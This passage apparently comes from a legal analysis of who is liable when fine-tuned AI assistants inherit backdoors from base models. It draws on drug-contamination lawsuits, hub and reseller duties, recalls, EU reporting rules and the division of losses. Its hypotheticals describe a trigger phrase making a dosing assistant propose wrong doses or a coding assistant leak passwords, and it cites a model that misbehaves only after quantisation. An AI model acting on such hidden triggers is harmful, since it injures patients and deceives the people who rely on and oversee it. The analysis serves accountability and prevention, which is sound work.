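Developers sometimes merge models, combining the weights of two or more into one, often by averaging them. Suppose B merges three medical models from three firms, and the result has a backdoor. If the originals still exist, the testers can try the trigger on each. But one firm may have deleted its model, or B may not have recorded which versions it used. If the originals were merged models too, the number of possible sources grows quickly. Two models that are harmless separately might also produce the backdoor when merged.

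American courts have two doctrines for harm that one of several parties must have caused. The first, alternative liability, comes from *Summers v. Tice* (1948). Two hunters fired shotguns at a quail, in the direction of a third man, Charles Summers. A pellet hit him in the eye, and nobody could tell whose gun it came from. The California Supreme Court held that because both hunters had been careless, each had to prove that the shot was not his. Neither could, so both were liable for the whole injury.

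The doctrine requires every defendant to have done something wrong, and courts usually want every possible culprit in the case. Probably only one of the three medical models had a backdoor, so the other two firms, which released sound models, are more like hunters who never fired. *Summers* would apply only if the patient could show that all three firms had been careless, for instance by not checking where their training data came from, and that their carelessness created the risk that injured the patient.

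The doctrine fits better when it is unclear whether the backdoor came from A's base model or B's own data. If neither firm screened its data and one of them must have let the backdoor in, they are in much the same position as the two hunters. The patient can sue both, and each firm has the records that might clear it.

The second doctrine comes from a drug case, *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Doctors had prescribed DES, a synthetic hormone, to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage, and some of the women's daughters developed cancer many years later. About 200 companies had made DES. Judith Sindell could not find out whose product her mother had taken, and the actual maker might not have been among the companies she sued. The California Supreme Court let her sue makers that together had a substantial share of the market. Each was liable for damages in proportion to its market share,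 unless it proved that it could not have made the pills her mother took. This rule is called market-share liability, and some other states have rejected it. The Dutch Supreme Court went further in a DES case in 1992 and held that each maker could be liable for the full loss.

Dividing liability by market share made sense for DES because the companies sold the same drug, so a company with 10% of sales had created about 10% of the risk. Base models are not interchangeable. If one developer's model has a backdoor and its competitors' models do not, dividing liability by downloads would make the competitors pay for a risk they did not create.

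*Sindell* comes closer to fitting when several products share one bad base. Suppose a hospital's programmers use three coding assistants built on the same backdoored model. One of them leaks a password, an attacker uses it to shut down the hospital's computers, and a patient is hurt. Nobody can tell which assistant leaked it. But fine-tuning may have left the backdoor at a different strength in each, so plain market shares would still be wrong. A court could multiply each product's share of use by its attack success rate:

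| Product | Share of use | Attack success rate | Share of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| First assistant | 50% | 20% | 26% |
| Second assistant | 30% | 95% | 74% |
| Third assistant | 20% | 0% | 0% |

This adjustment would be new for software, and courts have been wary of assigning liability by market share when products differ in how dangerous they are. In 1997 the Pennsylvania Supreme Court refused to do so for lead paint, partly because different pigments exposed children to different amounts of lead. The hospital patient could also sue the developer of the shared base model, which would be simpler.

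Good records make both doctrines unnecessary. The heparin investigators could match 54 reactions to the lot each patient had received. If an assistant's log recorded the fingerprint of the model that produced each answer, a court would rarely have to guess which model was responsible.

### Whether the wrong dose caused the injury

A patient who proves where the backdoor came from must still prove that it caused the injury. American courts divide this into general causation (whether the product can cause this kind of harm) and specific causation (whether it harmed this person). A claim can fail on either one, even when nobody disputes that the product was contaminated.

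The main heparin ruling on general causation is *In re Heparin Products Liability Litigation* (Carr, 2011). Carr, a federal judge in Ohio, managed the lawsuits from around the country. The defendants wanted him to dismiss seven categories of claims, most of which fell outside the definition that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used to identify cases. That definition covered reactions such as facial swelling, hives or a fall in blood pressure within an hour of a dose. During dialysis, reactions began after an average of 5.1 minutes.

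Carr dismissed claims in which the first symptom came more than sixty minutes after the dose. The patients' experts had relied on a study in which an enzyme's activity was still rising when the sixty-minute observation period ended. Carr accepted that a later reaction was plausible but found too large a gap between that measurement and the experts' conclusion. Patients whose symptoms began within the hour and then continued could still sue.

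Carr made an exception for heparin-induced thrombocytopenia, an immune reaction that lowers the number of platelets in the blood and usually takes four to fourteen days to develop. Ordinary heparin can cause it too, and no study of patients had shown that contaminated heparin made it more common. Carr still let a jury decide, because the patients had other credible scientific evidence. He also allowed claims over bleeding and clotting. He dismissed claims over heparin not given as a single large dose, but allowed those over heparin with less than 15% of the contaminant, because the defendants had not justified that cut-off.

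In 2014, an appeals court upheld the sixty-minute limit in *Rodrigues v. Baxter Healthcare Corp.* According to the Sixth Circuit Appellate Blog's *Sixth Circuit Upholds Exclusion of Expert Testimony*, the patient's expert could not explain how the contaminant would cause a delayed reaction. The limit suited an epidemic of sudden reactions, but a patient with a real, unusual reaction would lose unless someone had studied that kind of reaction.

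The first valsartan injury case failed on specific causation, meaning proof that the drug caused this patient's cancer. He began taking contaminated valsartan in about September 2016, learned he had liver cancer in August 2018, and died in March 2020. He also had cirrhosis, fatty liver disease, obesity and diabetes. According to the law firm O'Toole Scrivo's *New Jersey District Court Excludes Unreliable Plaintiff Expert Testimony* (2026), his expert, a cancer specialist, tried to rule out those conditions as the cause by arguing that without the contaminated pills he would not have developed cancer until about April 2023.

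Judge Renée Marie Bumb found this unreliable. The expert had assumed that the cirrhosis began no earlier than 2016, when doctors diagnosed it, and had taken her timetable from a study of patients with hepatitis C, a different disease. She had also treated obesity and diabetes as dangerous only because they lead to cirrhosis, although the research showed that each independently raises the risk of liver cancer.

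The expert also failed to show that the contaminant, NDMA, was a plausible cause. Alexander (2025), who writes from the defence side, reports that the expert could not say how much NDMA causes this cancer. Two studies of valsartan users had found a statistically significant increase in liver cancer, but one warned against inferring causation and the other called its results inconclusive. The patient's side had accepted that the case could not continue without the expert, so Bumb dismissed it before trial.

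Alexander works out what such studies imply for an individual. If exposure multiplies the risk by RR, the share of cancers among exposed people that is due to the exposure is:

(RR − 1) / RR

This probability passes 50% only when the risk more than doubles. Alexander's figures for the two studies come to about 14% and 11%, corresponding to risk increases of only 16% and 12%. On those numbers, a typical valsartan user with liver cancer would probably have developed it anyway. Not every court screens experts this strictly. In lawsuits over Tylenol and autism, a federal appeals court held that a trial judge had wrongly excluded the plaintiffs' experts, according to Law360's *2nd Circ. Says Tylenol Maker Must Face Autism, ADHD Suits*.

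The dosing assistant's patient has a large advantage over these plaintiffs, who can't test what would have happened to a man without valsartan. Anyone with the right version of the assistant can rerun the patient's record without the trigger phrase. If the assistant repeatedly proposes the wrong dose with the phrase and the right dose without it, the patient can show that the trigger caused the error. The patient must then show that the nurse gave the dose because the assistant proposed it, and the clinic's records may contain evidence of this.

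How hard the medical part is to prove depends on the injury. If the patient collapses within minutes of a tenfold overdose, the case resembles the heparin claims that survived. If the assistant proposed slightly too much of a drug for months and the patient's already weak kidneys failed, the case is more like the valsartan claims, and even perfect proof of the backdoor would not help much. European law might make it easier for that patient, since the directive's preamble gives the link between a medicine and a later illness as an example of something that can be excessively difficult to prove. But the patient would still have to show that the wrong doses were a likely cause, and a court could hardly accept a 14% chance as enough.

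## Model hubs, resellers and the withdrawal of a bad model

A's weights reached B through a hub, and B's assistant may reach the clinic through a reseller. Neither intermediary did any training. Drug wholesalers and pharmacies similarly pass on pills they did not make, and the valsartan litigation has tested what they owe patients.

### The valsartan wholesalers and pharmacies

The wholesalers and pharmacies first argued that a federal statute on tracing drugs, the Drug Supply Chain Security Act, displaced every claim against them. Kugler (2020) rejected that argument in *MTD Order 1*.

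In February 2021 Kugler dismissed the negligence claims against the wholesalers and pharmacies. The patients' lawyers had argued in a brief that these firms should have vetted the manufacturers and taken care in buying and reselling drugs. Kugler accepted that such duties might support a claim, but the complaints did not set them out. The complaints also treated wholesalers and pharmacies as one group and did not say what either had done wrong. He let the patients ask to amend them. The negligence claims against the manufacturers went ahead.

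Kugler dismissed the strict liability claims against pharmacies under the law of 29 jurisdictions, including California and New York, and let them proceed under the law of 23, including Ohio and Texas. (Iowa was on both lists.) California's rule comes from *Murphy v. E.R. Squibb & Sons*, a 1985 case about the hormone DES. The state's supreme court reasoned that a pharmacist mainly provides a professional service, and it feared that pharmacies would stop stocking useful but risky drugs if they were strictly liable.

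Thomas Vanaskie, a retired judge serving as the court's special master, again refused the negligence claims in October 2021, in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey's *Special Master Report on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Leave to Amend Master Complaints* (2021). The patients' amended complaints said that wholesalers should have done regular risk assessments, and that public filings and low prices should have made them suspicious. Vanaskie replied that the patients had cited no authority requiring a wholesaler to test a manufacturer's drugs, and had not alleged that any wholesaler or pharmacy knew of the contamination and failed to act. One retailer, Valisure, apparently tests the drugs it receives, but Vanaskie did not think this created a duty for the others.

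He did allow claims against pharmacies under several states' product liability statutes. The Ohio and New Jersey statutes exempt professionals who supply a product only as a minor part of a service, so those claims may depend on whether filling a valsartan prescription takes professional judgment, a question he left for later.

*Special Master Order No. 46* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, 2021) put these rulings into effect and gave the parties 21 days to object. The judge later allowed warranty claims under the laws of nearly two dozen jurisdictions (O'Sullivan, *Valsartan MDL Judge OKs Out-Of-State Litigants, More Claims*, 2022). The plaintiffs were still pursuing pharmacies and wholesalers as well as manufacturers when Kugler approved the class actions in February 2023, according to *Class-action lawsuits against generic Valsartan manufacturers moves forward* (2023),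 a statement from Slack Davis Sanger, one of the plaintiffs' law firms.

A model hub would want a court to apply Vanaskie's negligence reasoning to it. He relied partly on a federal appeals court's view that it makes no sense to require pharmacies to investigate thousands of drugs, especially when the FDA regulates drugs and their makers face extensive liability. The argument about the number of products is even stronger for a hub with hundreds of thousands of models. But no agency approves a model before release, and the person who uploaded it may be anonymous. A hub can also scan files automatically at little cost, whereas a pharmacy would need a laboratory. A court could therefore expect more from a hub than from a pharmacy without contradicting the valsartan rulings.

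### Innocent sellers

Many American states have innocent-seller statutes, which generally shield wholesalers and retailers from strict liability for passing on a defective product if they were not careless themselves. The valsartan wholesalers listed 25 states with such laws, but Judge Kugler refused to dismiss the claims on that basis in *MTD Opinion 4* (U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey, 2021). The statutes have many exceptions, and whether an exception applies usually depends on facts that emerge later in a case.

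Sellers commonly lose the protection if they knew of the defect, as in Delaware. Sellers that helped shape the product can also lose it. A court applying Georgia law let a claim continue against a seller of pressure cookers partly because its staff monitored production in China. The protection can also depend on whether the maker can pay. In Missouri, a court should not apply the statute unless it is clear that the patient could recover in full from the remaining defendants, which is a serious problem for a reseller whose supplier is insolvent or abroad.

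The European Union's Product Liability Directive has a narrower rule. A distributor becomes liable if the patient cannot identify a manufacturer, importer or similar party established in the EU, and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked. A reseller of B's assistant therefore has good reason to keep records of its supplier. If a hub counts as a distributor, it has a similar reason to identify its uploaders.

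### A hub that only hosts

A hub that only stores files may not need an innocent-seller statute, because it can argue that it isn't a seller. American courts have disagreed about whether Amazon is a seller of other merchants' products. In *Bolger v. Amazon.com* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for an outside merchant's laptop battery, since Amazon had stored and shipped the battery and taken the payment. The Texas Supreme Court held in *Amazon.com v. McMillan* (2021) that Amazon was not the seller of another merchant's product because it had never owned it. A hub that doesn't charge for downloads or choose what people upload has a better argument than Amazon had in either case.

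A hub can also rely on section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law under which a website is not treated as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. The hub would argue that model weights are such information. Courts have generally applied this protection even when the website knew the material was harmful, so a hub might be able to leave a proven backdoor online without owing the patient anything. The patient's best reply is that the claim is about supplying a defective product, not publishing a statement. A federal appeals court accepted that distinction in a 2019 case against Amazon, although Amazon won because it was not the seller. No court appears to have applied either argument to model weights.

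European law is stricter on hosting services that know they are hosting illegal content. Under the Digital Services Act, they lose their protection from liability if they do not remove it promptly. A model with a backdoor could count as illegal content if supplying it breaks product safety law, but that is also untested.

### A hub that scans and labels

Scanning models makes a hub more useful to B, but it may also make the hub easier to sue. If a scanner flags A's model and the hub ignores the warning, a patient can argue that the hub knew of the defect.

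An alarm is weak evidence of a defect, though, since a scanner with the error rates used earlier would raise about 20 false alarms for every correct one. A single alarm would hardly let a court say that the hub "knew" about the backdoor, but the court could reasonably expect the hub to display a warning or run a second test.

A label such as "scanned, no problems found" creates a different risk for the hub. In many states, a firm that takes on a safety task can be liable to third parties if it does the task carelessly and somebody relies on it. B, for example, might skip its own scan because the hub had already done one. A more general promise would probably not be enough to make the hub liable. Some valsartan plaintiffs pointed to statements in the wholesalers' codes of conduct, but Kugler dismissed their fraud claims partly because they had not shown whether or when they had seen those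 statements. The hub can reduce its risk by saying exactly what it scanned for. If the label mentions only bundled malicious code, B has no reason to think anyone has checked the weights for a backdoor.

After a workshop in April 2024, the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, suggested a broader check in *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain*. Before accepting an upload, hubs could review the model's documentation, including the description of the training data, the tests and the known limitations. This would not reveal a backdoor that the developer did not know about, but it might show that nobody had looked for one. The Partnership on AI also warns that such reviews could turn a neutral platform into a publisher.

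It would be unfortunate if the law made it safer for a hub not to check models for backdoors. Vanaskie's comment on Valisure adds to this concern, because it means one careful firm doesn't raise the standard for the rest. A legislature could correct this by protecting hubs that scan in good faith and act on what they find, and withdrawing protection from hubs that ignore a confirmed report.

### A host that sells access

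A cloud host that runs A's model on its own servers and charges for each use is much less like a wholesaler. It also chooses which models to offer and controls the only copy its customers use. According to the Partnership on AI, such a host can directly monitor how people use the model, which is generally impossible once somebody has downloaded the weights.

The host may also have altered the model. Many hosts quantise models, storing each weight with fewer digits to save memory. This is usually harmless, but *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (Egashira et al., 2024) showed that an attacker can prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and badly after this rounding. If the host's rounding activated a backdoor, the host would have trouble claiming to be a mere conduit, and B's tests of the original weights would have missed the problem.

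In the United States, the host can still argue that it sells a service and that strict liability applies only to products. It cannot argue this in Europe, where the directive covers software whether a customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. The host may count as the manufacturer if it offers the model under its own name.

### The clinic

Clinic C uses the assistant but does not sell it. American courts usually treat hospitals as service providers and do not hold them strictly liable for defects in the products they use on patients, so the patient would have to show that C was careless, perhaps because it let a nurse give an obviously excessive dose without checking with a doctor. Carelessness is difficult to show if the proposed dose looked plausible. It is much easier to show if C kept using the assistant after being warned about it, much as a dialysis centre would have no excuse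 for using a recalled lot of heparin.

Likewise, anyone who passes a model on unchanged has few legal duties before someone discovers the backdoor. After that, their duties depend mostly on whether they learn of it and how they respond.

### How a drug recall finds the pills

Drug makers number every batch, or lot, and print the number on the package. American manufacturing rules require them to record which ingredients went into each lot and which customers received it. When an ingredient turns out to be contaminated, the maker looks up the affected lots and tells the wholesalers that bought them. The wholesalers stop selling those lots and pass the notice to pharmacies and hospitals, which take the packages off their shelves. The maker then contacts a sample of customers to check that the notice arrived. Most drug recalls are formally voluntary, but a firm that refuses risks having the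 FDA seize its products.

Lot numbers let Baxter recall the nine lots of heparin linked to reactions first and the rest the following month. The delay was partly deliberate, because the FDA wanted to be sure another manufacturer could meet demand before hospitals lost their main supplier.

The valsartan recalls had to reach patients who already had the pills at home. About 1.5 million Americans took medicines containing valsartan in 2018, according to Slack Davis Sanger. The FDA published lists of recalled products so patients could check their bottles. It also told them not to stop taking the pills until they had a replacement, because untreated high blood pressure was a more immediate danger than a small added risk of cancer.

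Even these records have gaps. In one version of the valsartan complaint, a plaintiff from Georgia could name both the Walgreens that sold the pills and the wholesaler that had supplied it, but another Georgia plaintiff could name two pharmacies and no wholesaler. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey noted that the lawyers expected to fill such gaps with documents from the defendants and with the National Drug Code, a number that identifies a drug's supplier, strength and package size.

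### Recalling a file

A published model has no comparable list of customers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had over three million downloads a month from Hugging Face at the time. The paper contrasts it with GPT-4o, which OpenAI ran on its own servers. When an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively, OpenAI went back to the previous version. It couldn't have done that with gpt-oss-120b, because there is no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing copies they already have.

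Removing the model from the hub still helps. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* points out that stopping downloads slows a harmful model's spread, and that a safer replacement gives people a reason to switch. Neither step repairs B's assistant, which B built from a copy it downloaded months ago. B has to learn about the problem, find out whether the backdoor survived its own training, and release a new version if it did.

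A hub can find exact copies of a withdrawn release by comparing fingerprints, but this misses fine-tuned models and quantised copies. To find those, the hub needs lineage records, which show which model each upload came from. Hugging Face lets uploaders name the base model and draws a family tree from their answers, so the tree's accuracy depends on what they enter. If 70% of uploaders name the right base, the hub can trace 70% of the models made directly from A's release, but only about 34% (0.7^3) of those three steps away, because all three links have to be correct.

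Light fine-tuning changes a model's weights only slightly, so when an upload doesn't name its parent, a hub can often identify the parent by comparing the upload with well-known base models. The UK AI Security Institute compares such methods to fingerprinting in criminal forensics, because they are useful even though a determined person can evade them. It thinks the main obstacle is getting distribution platforms to adopt them. Evasion matters less for a recall than for a criminal investigation, because most fine-tuners have no reason to hide where their model came from.

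B can keep its own record more easily than anyone else can reconstruct it. Software firms increasingly keep a component list, often called a software bill of materials, that names each outside part of a product. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have entries for AI models and datasets. An entry for A's model should give its name and version, where and when B downloaded it, and the file's fingerprint. The entry needs more than the name because a developer can replace the file without changing the name. A company like DoorDash, with 25 Chinese model families in use, could then search its lists for a withdrawn model in minutes instead of having to ask every team.

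The withdrawal notice is harder to write than a drug recall notice. Publishing a drug's lot number doesn't help criminals, but publishing the trigger that B needs to test its assistant would let attackers set off the backdoor in every product that still has it. Security researchers usually tell affected firms privately and publish once most have fixed the problem. A can do that with customers it knows, but not with thousands of strangers who downloaded a free file. A sensible compromise would be to announce immediately that the release is unsafe, give its fingerprint, and for a few weeks share the trigger only with firms that identify themselves, so they can test their products. Some fine-tuners would be unable to test during that time, but they could still stop using the model.

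If clinic C relies on the assistant to catch dosing errors, switching it off overnight may harm more patients than a rare trigger would. The FDA's advice on valsartan suggests a compromise. B could block records that contain the trigger and require a pharmacist to approve every dose until a clean version is ready.

### The duty to warn after a sale

Most American states, though not all, recognise some duty to warn about a danger that a seller discovers after the sale. Section 10 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability makes a seller or other distributor liable for failing to warn if a reasonable person would have done so. It gives four conditions:

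1. The seller knows, or should know, that the product poses a substantial risk of harm.
2. The seller can identify the people who need the warning, and they are probably unaware of the risk.
3. The warning can reach them, and they can act on it.
4. The risk is great enough to justify the burden of warning.

Once B knows about the backdoor, all four are easy to satisfy. B has the names of its 500 clinics. Under the invented figures used earlier, the backdoor causes $3.65 million of harm a year, or $10,000 a day. If contacting a clinic costs $20, warning all 500 costs $10,000, so the notice pays for itself if it prevents one day's harm.

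A will rely on the second condition, because it does not know who downloaded its weights. Taken literally, that condition would reward A for keeping no records. But A can usually post a notice on the model's page, and a hub can email registered users who downloaded the file. A court applying a reasonable-person standard is unlikely to excuse A from such easy steps. Section 10 also covers distributors, so a hub that counts as one would have its own duty to pass on a confirmed warning.

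Under section 11 of the Restatement, a seller is liable for failing to recall a product only if a law or government order required the recall, or if the seller began one voluntarily and carried it out carelessly. No American law requires the recall of a general-purpose model, so A does not have to take its weights down. If it starts to, it has to do so carefully. Removing the main file but leaving the quantised copies on its own page might be careless.

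A may also worry that a withdrawal will look like an admission of fault. American federal courts generally don't allow a plaintiff to use a later safety measure as proof that the product was defective, although they have disagreed about whether this rule covers recalls. The European directive, by contrast, lists a recall among the circumstances a court considers when deciding whether a product was defective. That seems fair to patients, but it gives a European developer a reason to delay withdrawing a model.

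### Reporting to the authorities in Europe

The EU has several laws that require firms to report dangerous faults. They cover different parts of the chain from A to C.

| Law | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline | Whether it reaches A's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Resilience Act | Makers of products with digital elements | Vulnerabilities that an attacker is exploiting, and severe security incidents | First warning in 24 hours, fuller report in 72 | Unclear for weights alone |
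| AI Act, models with systemic risk | The model's provider | Serious incidents | Without undue delay | Yes, if the model has systemic risk |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | Serious incidents | Usually 15 days | No, only products built on them |
| Medical device rules | The device's manufacturer | Serious incidents | Usually 15 days | No, only products built on them |

The reporting duties in the Cyber Resilience Act began on 11 September 2026 and also cover products already on the market. The Act defines software as computer code, so A could argue that weights are data and therefore not covered. But releases usually include some code, and a court might find the distinction artificial because the weights determine everything the software does. A coding assistant built on the weights and sold commercially is clearly covered. B's dosing assistant is not covered if it is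 a medical device, because the Act leaves those to the medical device rules.

The Act also requires makers to report a vulnerability only when there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited it. If a researcher finds the backdoor before anyone uses it, the maker doesn't have to report it as an exploited vulnerability. The flawed code that CrowdStrike found in DeepSeek-R1 wouldn't qualify either unless an attacker had exploited it. The discovery that someone had poisoned A's training data might still count as a severe incident. From December 2027, manufacturers will have to keep component lists and tell the maker of a component about any vulnerability they find in it, so if B found the backdoor, it would have to tell A.

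The AI Act covers models directly, and its duty to report serious incidents applies even when the weights are free. But that duty is limited to models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes only when training took more than 10^25 operations. A's model took 3×10^24 in the earlier example, so A would probably not have to report the backdoor under this rule, however many products had inherited it.

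The rules for high-risk systems will eventually require deployers to report too. If clinic C identifies a serious incident, it will have to tell B immediately, and then the authorities. This could be the most useful of these duties, because C is likely to see the wrong dose first. But if the assistant is a medical device, the AI Act leaves most incident reports to the existing device rules.

Hubs have almost no reporting duties. According to the preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act, merely hosting software on an open repository does not make a hub its distributor, and the AI Act's reporting rules apply to providers and deployers. Yet a researcher who finds a backdoor may well contact the hub first, especially if the developer is anonymous. The Partnership on AI recommends that hubs set up channels for reporting incidents and decide in advance when they will stop hosting a model. A law could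 also require a hub that confirms a reported backdoor to notify the model's developer, every registered user who downloaded the model, and everyone who uploaded a model listed as derived from it.

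## Dividing the loss among the parties

A withdrawal notice comes too late for anyone the backdoor has already harmed. If that person sues, a court has to decide which losses qualify for compensation and how much each party must pay. These decisions matter most when the patient cannot reach A, which released the faulty model, through the courts.

### Which losses count

Every liability system recognises the loss of a patient who receives a wrong dose. The Product Liability Directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and the resulting lost wages and care costs. It also covers damage to a consumer's property and the destruction or corruption of a consumer's data. It does not cover damage to the defective product itself or to property used only for work. Only people, not companies, can claim under it. Under its preamble, purely financial loss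 and breaches of privacy do not trigger liability on their own.

American tort law has a similar limit, the economic loss rule. In *East River Steamship Corp. v. Transamerica Delaval* (1986), faulty turbines on four supertankers had damaged only themselves, and the US Supreme Court refused to let the companies that chartered the ships recover repair costs and lost income in tort. It reasoned that commercial buyers can bargain for a warranty or a lower price. Most states follow some version of this rule, with varying exceptions. So B can seldom use tort law to make A pay for retraining the assistant on another base or refunding 500 clinics, and A's "as is" licence leaves B little to claim in contract.

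Now suppose the backdoor steals passwords instead of changing doses. B sells a coding assistant, and clinic C's programmers use it. When the trigger appears in a piece of code, the assistant sends a file of passwords to an attacker, who copies C's patient records, wipes C's files and shuts the clinic down for two weeks. The total loss is again $10 million. The amounts below are invented.

| Loss | Amount | Under the directive | In American tort law |
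|---|---|---|---|
| A patient gets worse because an operation is delayed | $1 million | Covered | Covered, if the patient can link the harm to the leak |
| Patients lose money to identity thieves | $1 million | Not covered | Depends on the state |
| C rebuilds its systems and files | $3 million | Not covered | Disputed, because courts disagree on whether data is property |
| C loses income while it is closed | $4 million | Not covered | Usually not covered |
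| C notifies patients and pays fines | $1 million | Not covered | Usually not covered |

Nine tenths of the loss can't be recovered under the directive, though some of it may be recoverable under other laws. European data protection law lets patients claim compensation from C for breaches of that law, and in *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018) the Pennsylvania Supreme Court let a hospital group's employees sue it over stolen personal data, although their losses were purely financial. But both kinds of claim are against the organisation that held the data, not A or B. C then has to rely on its contract with B. If C pays $50,000 a year for the assistant and the contract limits B's liability to a year's fees, C can recover at most $50,000 of its $8 million.

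Most of the backdoors in the experiments described earlier stole credentials or private information, and such theft causes the kind of losses that product liability law covers worst.

The *AI LEAD Act*, a pending bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2025, would cover more of these losses because it counts "financial or reputational injury" as harm. Its headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", and its definition of a claimant includes corporations, but the section that creates the right to sue lists only attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. C might therefore have a recognised loss but no right to sue for it.

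### Shares of a $10 million judgment

Suppose the injury to the patient who got the wrong dose costs $10 million. A jury assigns 60% of the responsibility to A for releasing the model, 30% to B for selling an assistant it had barely tested, and 10% to C because a nurse gave an odd-looking dose without checking it. A cannot be reached, but B and C can both pay.

Under several liability, each defendant owes only its own share, so the patient collects $3 million from B and $1 million from C but does not recover the other $6 million. Some states instead reallocate a missing share among the remaining parties in proportion to their own shares. B's share is 30% and C's is 10%, so B would pay three quarters of the whole loss and C one quarter.

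Under joint and several liability, the patient can collect all $10 million from either of them. A defendant that pays more than its share can then recover the excess from the others through a right of contribution. In the table, contribution covers only each party's original share, although some states spread the missing share at this stage too.

| Rule | B finally pays | C finally pays | The patient goes without |
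|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $3 million | $1 million | $6 million |
| Reallocation in proportion | $7.5 million | $2.5 million | Nothing |
| Joint and several, patient collects from B | $9 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| Joint and several, patient collects from C | $3 million | $7 million | Nothing |

The last row shows the usual objection to joint liability, which is that a clinic that was 10% responsible pays 70% of the loss because the patient's lawyer chose to pursue it. The best-known example is *Walt Disney World Co. v. Wood* (1987), in which the Florida Supreme Court made Disney pay 86% of a visitor's loss after a jury had found it 1% at fault. Florida's legislature later abolished the rule for most negligence cases. The case for joint liability is that someone must bear A's share when A cannot pay, and under several liability that is always the patient, who did nothing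 wrong.

Many states mix the two rules. California makes defendants jointly liable for economic losses such as medical bills but only severally liable for pain and suffering. If $4 million of the patient's loss is economic, B and C together owe all of that plus their combined 40% share of the other $6 million, or $6.4 million in total. But the limit on liability for pain and suffering doesn't help B much if the patient sues in strict liability. In *Wimberly v. Derby Cycle Corp.* (1997), a case about a bicycle, a California appeals court held that a company in the chain of distribution could not reduce its liability by blaming others in the same chain. Under that holding, B would be liable for A's 60% share as well as its own 30%.

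Everyone liable under the directive is jointly and severally liable to the patient, and national law governs contribution between them. C is not liable under the directive because it only used the product, but it may be liable under national negligence law.

Indemnity moves the whole loss to another party, whereas contribution moves only what a party has paid beyond its own share. American courts often allow indemnity to a seller who only passed on someone else's defect, so B could claim the whole loss from A if B had not been careless. Contracts can create or reverse this right, and Williams and colleagues point out that the terms between a base developer and a fine-tuner could include an indemnity clause in favour of either. If A had enough bargaining power, it could require B to repay whatever a patient wins from A. A, which holds the training data, would then have no financial reason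 to search it.

### Makers who are abroad, insolvent or unknown

Contribution and indemnity are worth nothing against a company that cannot or will not pay. If A or B is outside the European Union, the directive also allows claims against the importer of the product or component and the maker's authorised representative. If there is neither, a firm that stores and dispatches the product can be liable.

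These rules suit physical goods better than downloaded software. If B is a European company, the patient can sue B. If B is American and C buys the assistant directly from B's website, there may be no importer, because C uses the product and does not put it on the market. Nobody stores or dispatches the product either. The EU AI Act requires foreign providers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU, and that representative appears to fit the directive's broad definition. But the Act exempts free and open-source models without systemic risk, so A probably would not have a representative if its model qualifies as open-source.

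In the United States, a court first needs jurisdiction over A. Robert Nicastro lost four fingers in New Jersey to a metal-shearing machine that a British company had sold through an American distributor. In *J. McIntyre Machinery v. Nicastro* (2011), the Supreme Court held that he could not sue the company in New Jersey because it had not directed its business at the state. A developer that posts weights for the whole world could make the same argument more strongly.

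A patient who wins in court still has to collect the money. The United States and China have no treaty on enforcing each other's court judgments. Chinese courts have recognised a few American ones, but a plaintiff cannot count on it, and courts in many countries refuse to enforce punitive damages. Collecting is easier if the developer has a subsidiary, bank account or paying customers in the country where the patient sued. Moonshot's commercial partnership over Kimi, for example, might give a patient some revenue to pursue. A developer that earns nothing from its free weights may have no assets that the patient can reach.

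Under the U.S. Senate bill, a foreign developer would have to name an agent in the United States before making its product available there. The patient's lawyers could then deliver the lawsuit to that agent instead of sending it abroad. This would solve only the easiest part of the problem, because the agent would not have to pay the judgment.

Insurance is a better answer if B has enough of it. General liability policies cover bodily injury, and separate cyber policies cover many losses from stolen passwords. But since January 2026 American insurers have had standard wording for excluding generative AI from general liability policies, so B needs to check its policy for that exclusion before relying on it.

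Inherited backdoors are also hard to insure because one backdoor can cause many claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 fine-tuners, each with a one in 1,000 chance of a $10 million claim in a given year. If they use unrelated base models, the insurer can expect about one claim a year. If they all use A's model, it can expect no claims in 999 years out of 1,000 and $10 billion in claims in the other year. The average annual loss is the same, but few insurers could survive a $10 billion loss. An insurer would therefore want to know which base model each customer uses, and might charge less for an uncommon one.

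A compensation fund can pay when there is no solvent defendant. The American vaccine injury programme, for instance, draws on a tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. The directive allows member states to use such schemes, preferably without public money, when every liable party is insolvent or none can be identified. A fund for inherited backdoors could not tax free downloads, but it could charge firms that sell products built on the downloaded models. It would be most useful in cases of poisoned data, where A may be bankrupt and the attacker unknown. Patients would still have to show that a backdoor hurt them, and careful firms would subsidise careless ones unless the charge depended on what each firm had checked.

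### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

How the loss is divided also affects whether the next backdoor is stopped. This is the reason for placing the loss on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost.

For planted training data, that is nearly always A. In the earlier examples, a scan of the weights cost $1,500 and an audit of A's data and records cost $200,000. If 1,000 fine-tuners each did both, they would spend $201.5 million. If A could search its own data for $1 million, it could do that and run the same scan once, protecting all 1,000 fine-tuners for about half a percent of that sum.

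Other precautions are the fine-tuner's responsibility. Comparing a download with the published fingerprint costs 1,000 firms about $10,000 in total, and A cannot do it for them. Only B can test whether B's own training has activated a nearly dormant backdoor, although A could try a few popular training sets before release, as Gloaguen and colleagues did. Hacker and Holweg recommend a similar division, in which the base developer tests the model in general settings and the fine-tuner tests the adapted version where people will use it.

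If A planted the backdoor and is beyond the reach of the courts, the threat of liability will not deter A. The cheapest useful precaution is then for B to choose a different supplier.

Placing the loss on B can still influence A, because developers that don't screen their data may lose paying customers. This incentive is weaker for a developer that gives its weights away, since it loses a download rather than revenue.

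### Four rules compared

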